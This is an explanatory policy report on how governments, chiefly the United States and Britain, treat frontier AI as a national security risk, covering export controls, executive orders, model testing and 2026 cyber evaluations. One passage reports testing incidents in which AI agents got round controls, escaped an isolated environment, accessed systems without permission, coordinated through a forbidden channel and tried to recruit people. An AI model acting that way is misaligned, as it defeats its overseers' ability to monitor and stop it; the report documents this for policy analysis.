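# Which governments treat AI as a national security risk, and why many do not

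## What counts as treating AI as a national security risk

Governments differ widely in how far they treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, meaning the protection of the state's survival and its people's safety. A few have assigned intelligence agencies and testing laboratories to work on AI, while many others treat it mainly as a matter of economic growth, public services or consumer protection. Comparing governments is difficult because almost all of them now call AI important, and two ministers who both speak of "AI security" may be worried about different things.

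### Frontier models and why states care who builds them

The disagreement mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and help plan a laboratory experiment, whereas earlier AI systems did one job each. These models increasingly also work as agents, which take a goal from a person and carry out the steps on a computer over hours or days with little further instruction. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and nearly all the companies that train them, known as frontier developers, are in the United States or China. Most other states use what those companies sell or give away.

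*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is an early and fairly complete statement of the security view. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can add to a state's power and also cause mass destruction. Its economic argument is that if AI agents can do the work of skilled staff, money spent on chips buys something close to a workforce, so a country's international influence comes to depend less on its population and more on its stock of chips and the quality of its models. Its military argument is that a sufficiently capable AI would speed up all weapons research at once. This might produce a cyberweapon that disables a rival's infrastructure in a single attack, or a way to find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that states hide to preserve their nuclear deterrent.

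Hendrycks and colleagues drew a three-part strategy from this. The first part is a standoff they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. The second is to keep advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from terrorists and small hostile states. The third is to manufacture chips at home, because the current supply depends so heavily on Taiwan.

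Security specialists disagree about where the main danger lies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that can match people across most useful tasks. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period when no state can tell how far its rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. By contrast, Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem, since companies and countries in a hurry take less care over safety. James Fearon doubts that any AI would let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, and worries more about small groups acquiring biological or chemical weapons. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's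 AI, so a mistaken fear could start a war as easily as a correct one.

### Four risks that governments can recognise separately

These arguments, and the policies governments build on them, concern four dangers. Rivalry risk is the danger that another state gains military or economic power by leading in AI. Misuse risk is the danger that people use AI to do serious harm, for example by launching cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Loss-of-control risk is the danger that an AI system acts outside human oversight and that nobody can readily stop or correct it. Dependence risk is the danger that a state relies on foreign models, chips or data centres that others can cut off, alter or attack.

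A government can take one of these concerns seriously and neglect the others, partly because the remedies differ. Fear of a rival is a reason to build AI faster and to keep chips from that rival. Fear of misuse is a reason to test models and limit who can use their most dangerous abilities. Fear of losing control is a reason for monitoring, containment and perhaps delay. A government worried about dependence may spend heavily on sovereign AI (models, chips or data centres that the state controls) and still employ nobody who could tell whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

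The remedies can also work against one another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines how American companies adopted the language of national security when the federal government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. The paper argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, opponents of regulation have a nearly irresistible case, because a choice among several reasonable rules becomes a question of national survival. On this account, great alarm about AI can lead a government to do less about misuse and loss of control. But the remedies do not always conflict. Guarding model weights against theft, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, protects a country's lead and also keeps the model away from criminals.

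Dependence on foreign suppliers has an odd place in this literature. Hendrycks and colleagues name three threats (rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI) and discuss the supply of chips under competitiveness. That ordering suits a country with its own frontier developers. A government with none may see a foreign company's or president's power to cut off its access as the most immediate danger.

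### Securitisation

Political scientists call the process by which an issue becomes a security matter "securitisation". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central text of the Copenhagen School. According to E-International Relations, a website for students of the subject, the school holds that something becomes a security issue when somebody presents it as an existential threat that demands immediate and extraordinary measures. The threatened object might be the state, the economy or a way of life. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treated this presentation as a speech act, like making a promise or naming a ship, in which "by saying the words, something is done" (quoted by E-International Relations).

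For a government, securitisation is the process of coming to present an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. An audience, such as a parliament, the public or an allied government, also has to accept this claim and tolerate the measures that follow.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies this to AI and gives American export controls, the legal limits on selling goods such as advanced AI chips to particular countries or buyers, as a case where securitisation succeeded. Talk of strategic competition with China had already prepared the audience. The paper also predicts that securitisation should fail with people who know AI through published research and everyday products, because they can weigh an abstract warning against their own experience. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, adds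 that the impulse to securitise AI is global but its meaning depends on local institutions. Chinese officials, for instance, tend to see AI as a threat to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive state controls.

The theory has two shortcomings for comparing governments. It does not address whether a threat is real, so a heavily securitised issue may be trivial. Its original form also focuses mostly on dramatic speech. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, replied that security policy also grows out of routine office work that never mentions survival. A laboratory that quietly tests each new model for its ability to help hackers is doing security work, regardless of what the prime minister has said about it. Any fair test has to look at both what governments say and what their offices do.

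### Five signs of recognition

Five signs, taken together, give a workable test of whether a government treats AI as a national security risk:

1. An official threat assessment or security strategy names AI as a danger. Praise for AI as an opportunity, or as a tool for the army and police, does not count.
2. A state body can test advanced models or receives secret information about them. The usual form is an AI security institute, which tests models and advises government; some countries call it an AI safety institute. The British one, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The most useful arrangement is pre-release access, which lets the government test a model before the developer releases it.
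3. The government has committed money to reducing one of the four risks. General subsidies for AI research or for companies that adopt AI do not count.
4. The law gives officials powers over developers or operators, such as the power to demand information, require a test or halt a deployment. Voluntary agreements do not count, however well they work.
5. A plan exists for a serious AI incident, and it settles who takes charge, whom the developer must tell and how to isolate the system.

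A law or a team of specialists is a stronger sign than a sentence in a strategy, because it takes much more money or political effort. Each sign also has to be tied to a specific risk, since a government may have strong powers against one danger and none against another. Export controls, for example, are strong evidence that a government recognises rivalry risk, but they restrict chip sellers and not the conduct of the country's own AI developers. Some arrangements between intelligence agencies and developers are presumably classified, so outsiders will sometimes score a government lower than it deserves.

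A government can call AI "strategic" and still show none of the five signs that it treats AI as a national security risk. Suppose the digital ministry of a country of 30 million people publishes a National AI Strategy, and the prime minister's foreword calls AI "a strategic technology for our nation". The plan includes 400 million euros for a data centre and university posts, a voluntary charter of ethical principles for companies, and a target for the number of small firms using AI. The money is meant for economic growth. The intelligence service's annual threat assessment covers terrorism, espionage and smuggling but not AI. Officials have no more access to AI models than the public can buy. The data protection authority can fine a company that mishandles personal records, but nobody can order a developer to do anything about a dangerous model. If an AI agent ran out of control in the hospital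 network, the national computer emergency team would treat it as an ordinary intrusion and have no agreed contact at the company that made the model.

The score would change if the cabinet had approved the data centre because a foreign supplier might one day cut the country off. The money would then count as recognition of dependence risk, though the other three risks would still go unrecognised. Real strategies are hard to interpret largely because the same building can serve a growth policy or a security policy, and readers can tell which only from the stated reasons and the conditions on the money.

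### What happened in 2026

Until 2026, governments could treat much of this as speculation about future systems. That became harder in April, when the American developer Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it could find and exploit software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

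Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other bodies that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and the American government then issued an order. Only some other governments obtained access to restricted models. In its announcement, Anthropic raised two of the four risks, warning of misuse and also invoking rivalry by arguing that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

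A developer has commercial reasons to describe its product as formidable, so the independent check matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. These results support the claim of a large advance, though against an easy target.

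Restricting a model's release also does not hold back an ability for long. In mid-2026 AISI compared the cyber abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models. Two recent Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Anthropic had also widened access by October, when it offered later Mythos models to security professionals who pass its checks.

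The events of the summer concerned loss of control. In several cases, AI agents under test took actions on real systems that their operators had not intended. The British minister for AI reported on them to Parliament in September, and *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) covers incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Agents got round technical controls, and one broke out of an isolated test environment. Some accessed outside systems without permission. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel they were not meant to have, and in others, agents tried to get real people to act on their behalf. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) also lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models reached real systems during security evaluations.

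How alarming these incidents are depends on which facts are given more weight. Every incident arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some of the environments had faulty settings, and some agents had been told they were in a simulation. Narayan judged that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all of the incidents. However, the affected organisations had met their countries' cyber security standards, and AISI, whose job is to handle such models carefully, had an incident of its own. The cases fit the first half of the definition of loss of control, an AI system acting outside human oversight. They fit the second half less well, because AISI halted the relevant work, although it could do so only after detecting the problem.

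The year's clearest measurement came on December 1. AISI had spent five months building a harder simulated company network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, had reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to discover. This one, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the scores for the three OpenAI models that took the test:

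| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber ability. OpenAI gives that rating only to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

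Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. No human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. The models also ran with their cyber safeguards off, so AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the scores do not describe what a member of the public could do with them. Those safeguards offer a security service limited reassurance, because a thief who stole the weights could try to remove them, and so could anyone who downloaded an open model of equal skill. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open model of that skill would arrive between March and June 2027.

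Damage on a matching scale had not appeared by the autumn. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC responded to the December result without waiting for such a rise. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

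## The United States

The United States can act on frontier AI more directly than any other government except perhaps China's. Most of the leading developers are American companies subject to American law, as is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips they use. In 2026 President Donald Trump's administration used this power unevenly. It controlled which foreign buyers could get advanced chips and assigned an intelligence agency to decide which models are dangerously good at hacking, but it let developers choose whether to cooperate with the tests. Officials wrote at length about rivalry with China. They treated misuse mostly as a cyberattack problem and left the risk of losing control of AI largely to the companies.

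### What the intelligence agencies told Congress

Every year the American intelligence agencies give Congress a public report on the main threats to the country. In the *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and put it at the start of a chapter on technology, ahead of the pages on war, space and cyberattacks. The agencies did not list AI among their top concerns for the American homeland, which were organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction.

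The agencies discuss rivalry risk most fully. They describe China as the most capable competitor and expect it to try to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They say it has a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and a growing number of foreign partnerships. They discuss dependence risk in relation to chips. Only a few regions can make the most advanced chips, so the agencies call the ability to design and produce them at home an economic and geopolitical priority.

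The assessment covers loss of control only briefly. The agencies write that humans must "maintain control of the machines", and that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before wide deployment. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to senators on March 18, saying that people must stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

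Misuse by criminals or terrorists gets the weakest coverage. The AI section mentions only in general terms that AI might assist weapons design and cyber operations, and it does not discuss biological weapons. The separate cyber section covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs without mentioning AI. Gabbard partly filled this gap when she told the senators that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. She cited an August 2025 extortion campaign in which attackers used an AI tool against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions.

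The treatment is thin partly because the agencies used information available up to March 14, some weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the assessment with its two predecessors and finds AI far more prominent, as a force that shapes every other threat. But the 2024 edition had warned that authoritarian governments would use generative AI for repression abroad, and officials at that year's hearing spoke about election interference. Both subjects had almost vanished by 2026, perhaps for political reasons. The administration had meanwhile ended federal work against disinformation, so their absence is poor evidence that the threat had shrunk.

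### Executive Order 14409

Mythos changed the administration's priorities within weeks. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which praises light regulation but acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". An executive order lets the president direct what federal agencies do under existing law, but it cannot by itself create new legal duties for companies.

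Much of the order concerns cyber defence. Officials had 30 days to strengthen military and civilian government networks, and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to patch first. The clearinghouse is a sensible response to a model that finds thousands of flaws at once, since software maintainers cannot fix them all in the same week.

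The part that deals with the models themselves sets out a procedure, which agencies had 60 days (until August 1) to design:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The director first consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
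3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The first two steps are unusual. The NSA can judge a model against secret knowledge of how real attacks work, and keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass. But outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies or why a model fell above or below it. Choosing the NSA also moved authority away from civilians. The Commerce Department already had an AI security institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been testing models under voluntary agreements since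 the Biden administration. The center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role in the new procedure.

The last two steps are entirely voluntary. A developer that refused to submit a model would break no rule in the order, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) points out that companies need not share information about their latest models. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the framework. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, who may have it well before the public does.

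Under a further clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as their authority to create a licence, but Congress could still require one by statute, so the clause is narrower than the ban on licensing that press accounts described. It still shows that the administration wanted to see dangerous models early but did not want the power to stop them.

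Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier outline of the order, seen by its sister publication Nextgov/FCW, called for a longer period of access before public release, 90 days, and that the administration dropped this proposal about two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. It is unclear how far the administration retreated, because *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22. Both accounts can be right if the outline was older than the leaked draft, or if the 90-day period was among the few things that changed. In either case, access was voluntary in the final version, and a longer voluntary period would have given testers more time but no more authority.

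Under the procedure, the NSA director designates models for their cyber abilities alone, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order contains no test for whether a model evades oversight. Its section on crime directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which assumes that a person is responsible for the intrusion.

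### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days later Trump signed a second document, addressed to the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments with a security role. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), usually shortened to NSPM-11, is about the government's own use of AI. Its stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, and it arranges policy under four headings that it calls pillars:

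- **Adoption.** Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove barriers to rapid use, and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation.** They should start from commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, and build their own only where security or the mission requires it.
- **Assurance.** The systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
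- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain responsible for what happens.

NSPM-11 also cancelled President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, whose title, as recorded in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, included "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". Biden's memorandum had made the Commerce Department's institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models, and had listed biological and chemical risks and the autonomy of AI systems among the things to test for. The June 2 order replaced the part of this work that dealt with cyber abilities. Neither June document gives any agency an equivalent public instruction to test commercial models for biological risk. Agencies were to write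 a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex, so some of the missing detail may exist but not be public.

The memorandum also requires the director of national intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American national security, economic security or competitiveness. This covers everything from chips and data centres to applications, as well as foreign "AI governance and policies". A foreign regulation that hurts American companies could therefore become a target for intelligence collection, although the State Department must also plan how to share findings with allies. The NSA and other agencies are to help willing companies protect their models against theft and malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

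The published text defines "AI incident response" as covering preparation for malfunctions and attacks as well as recovery from them, but does not use the term again. It does not specify who would take charge of a serious incident or what a developer would have to report, though the classified annex may. For the fifth sign of recognition, an incident plan, the United States has made only a definition public.

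### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

NSPM-11's assurance section requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Grouping suppliers with adversaries makes sense given a dispute that had become public that February.

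Anthropic had been supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon, including for classified work, on terms that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts to allow any lawful use. The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law set the limits on military action, and that a private company should not have a veto during an operation. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could assemble lawfully purchased data into surveillance on a scale that existing law was not written to address.

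Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up the two limits. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute.

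NSPM-11 turns the Pentagon's side of the argument into general policy, though it does not name Anthropic. It blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House.

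This is a form of dependence risk that few other countries would consider, because the supplier is a domestic company. It also shows that having its own frontier developers does not give a government control of the technology. The clause also weakens a safeguard against the other risks. One way to stop misuse or halt a system that misbehaves is for the developer to restrict or switch off its model, but the memorandum takes that decision away from the developer in military systems. The government must still make its systems controllable, which NSPM-11 defines as being able to monitor them and take corrective action. Whether this arrangement is safer depends on whether military staff understand a model's failures as well as the people who trained it.

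Anthropic and the administration continued to cooperate after the quarrel. By April they were discussing the abilities of Mythos, and in September Amodei sat with other executives at the White House.

### The September order and accord

On September 29 Trump signed an executive order and, with the heads of six companies, an agreement. The two are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "super intelligence". The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the government now prefers "super intelligence" in official documents and communications. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in almost every field. Because American officials now use nearly the same word for all AI, its use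 in a federal document is no evidence that the writer expects such a system.

The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has more content. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of checks:

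| Layer | Who does it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
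| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of the above and see that the company acts on them |

Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That promise followed the summer's testing incidents, four of which Anthropic had reported. The accord therefore covers both biological misuse and loss of control, which the June order had left out.

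The industry accord gives the state no role in enforcement. A company's internal teams and outside auditor report to a committee of its own board. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, although the signatories accepted that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance took the same position that day, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

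The four layers resemble banks' internal risk controls, except that a public supervisor oversees those controls and can demand documents and impose penalties. Under the accord, a board that released a model despite an alarming audit would break a promise to the president but would not break the law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, on October 4, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, who had succeeded Gabbard as director of national intelligence. Other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'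 led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Trump told the Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Trump did not say what powers it has to give orders, and The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) found no specific actions or oversight arrangements in the announcement. The force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is February 1, 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

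The choice of leader is the strongest security signal in the announcement. Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge suggests that the White House no longer sees AI mainly as a matter for its science and technology advisers. However, the director of national intelligence has no authority over private companies. Ferguson's commission has some because it can sue firms for unfair or deceptive conduct, but Congress designed that power for consumer protection. Clayton can share classified information and push agencies to work together, but any power to require a test or delay a release would have to come from somewhere else.

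### Chip export controls

The government does have binding law to address rivalry risk. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the machinery for making them. A company that sells without a licence risks heavy fines and criminal prosecution. The reasoning behind the controls matches the threat assessment's remark that advanced chips underpin the most advanced AI research. Chips are also the easiest part of AI development for a government to restrict, because they are physical goods that very few companies can produce, while models are easy to copy and researchers can move.

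Trump kept the export controls but loosened some of them. In May 2025 the administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip purchases by most of the world. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved customers in China, and that the American government would receive a quarter of the proceeds. Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, officials would review each licence application for such sales instead of presuming they would refuse it. Sellers had to show, among other things, that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips and that sales to China would not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. The change did not apply to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The department uses licences differently for the Gulf states, to attach conditions to large exports.

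The dispute over H200 sales is about what the controls are meant to achieve. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who rely on American chips will be slower to adopt domestic ones, and that the revenue funds Nvidia's next generation of chips. Opponents reply that computing power is China's main shortage, so each chip sold narrows the American lead. Officials who fully accepted the opponents' argument would not have approved the sales, and a share of the proceeds is a strange condition to put on a security measure. The effect of the controls is also hard to judge, because Chinese open models are only months behind in cyber ability, but nobody knows how long the lag would have been if China had been able to buy any chip.

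The NSA's new procedure for American models does not have the legal force of these export controls. An American company can release a model without federal permission, though it may need permission to export the kind of chips used to train it.

### Trump's statements and the new Congress

Trump's own remarks on AI varied during the autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. The accord followed two weeks later and included a promise that models would not hack on their own initiative. In October Trump described AI as something "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and put the intelligence chief in charge of it. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters (2026) in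 *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

Between September and November, Trump stopped dismissing the risks and began to talk about managing them. He still opposed binding rules, and he still judged how cautious the country could be by comparing it with China. American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI risks, but those talks have produced no American rule for developers.

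Legislation could now come from the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas don't need the president's signature, and a committee could use them to demand a developer's test results or an account of an incident, which no agency can do under the June order. Congress also controls spending. Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11 both depend on money that Congress has approved or may approve later, and the order's only funding instruction for AI security is to look for existing grants that officials could redirect.

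New laws are harder, since Trump can veto them and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Several proposals are already circulating. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an annotated reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, dates two of them to the first week of June. One is a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan called the Great American AI Act, and the other is a blueprint from OpenAI. OpenAI's plan includes what it calls "reverse federalism", under which federal law would adopt rules that states have passed or are considering. California, for example, enacted a law in 2025 that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Such state laws are the closest the country has to legal powers over frontier developers, and the officials who hold those powers have no access to federal intelligence.

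A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, as the researchers define it, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. Neither looks likely to get past a president who rejects robust regulation. Requiring companies to report incidents, or to give the government the access it now only requests, would be much less demanding, and most of the companies have already promised more in the accord.

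### A turn to caution, or adoption with voluntary checks

One of two current interpretations of this record is that the administration has become more cautious. It came to office promising to remove constraints on AI developers, and within eighteen months it was designing secret tests for their models. Defense One dates the shift to the arrival of Mythos and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber deepened the concern. On this interpretation, the September accord and the appointment of an intelligence chief are further moves towards caution, and legislation, which the accord mentions as a possibility, could follow.

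On the second reading, speed is the main policy and the checks protect it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Axios had made a similar point about the June order, which it thought let the White House postpone deciding on real rules. NSPM-11 fits this reading best, because adoption is its first pillar and the complaint in its opening paragraphs is that previous administrations were too slow.

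The second reading explains more of the documents. Whenever officials had to choose between imposing a duty and making a request, they made a request, and the only binding instrument applies to exports. But the first reading is right about hacking. An administration interested only in speed would have had no reason to create a classified threshold or involve the NSA, and the White House did both when it saw evidence from a specific model. This suggests that it responds to demonstrated dangers and discounts predicted ones. If so, the British institute's December 1 test results are more likely to change policy than another warning about extinction.

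The missing legal powers matter less if the government can get its way without them, and it has a good deal of leverage. The developers want federal contracts, export licences and help against foreign theft, and the treatment of Anthropic in February showed all of them how a quarrel could hurt them. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order for the legal publication Lawfare "AI Governance by Phone Call", as Pompilio notes, and the phrase suits the arrangement. Anthropic, for example, briefed officials on Mythos before any order existed. Informal pressure is also quick, whereas a licensing law might take years to pass and be out of date by the time it took effect.

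This kind of pressure works best when conditions are calm and companies want something from Washington. It is much less reliable when a developer believes a month's delay would lose it the market to a competitor, or when the president wants the model released. It also lasts only while the officials who apply it remain in office. Biden's memorandum lasted about nineteen months, and a successor could cancel Trump's in the same way.

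Companies willing to cooperate still need government staff to work with. Executive Order 14409 relies partly on the United States Tech Force, a programme launched in December 2025 to recruit technical specialists, and directs the personnel office to expand its routes for hiring cybersecurity staff. Defense One reports that the programme had recruited ten people by late May. The NSA has far more expertise, but it must now test models, help run the clearinghouse and advise companies on security alongside its ordinary work. A 30-day window is short for examining a frontier model, so most of the preparation has to happen before a developer hands one over, as the British institute's long work on its Zero Energy network showed.

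## The United Kingdom

The British government's position is almost the reverse of the American one. It has little power over the companies that train frontier models, because nearly all of them are foreign. Even Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, belongs to an American firm. But Britain has run a state laboratory to test those models since 2023, and its ministers talk about losing control of AI more directly than the White House does. Britain's main weakness is legal. In early December 2026, no British statute dealt specifically with frontier developers, and the bill that might reach some of them was still moving between the two Houses of Parliament.

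### From Bletchley Park to the AI Security Institute

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government brought ministers and AI companies to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the governments there signed a declaration that attributed substantial risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Loss of control has therefore been part of British policy on frontier AI almost from the beginning.

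Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that ministers had set up earlier in the year. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out a plan for officials to first find out what advanced models could do, then use their findings to inform regulation. Three years later, Britain has done a great deal of this research but has made very little use of it in regulation.

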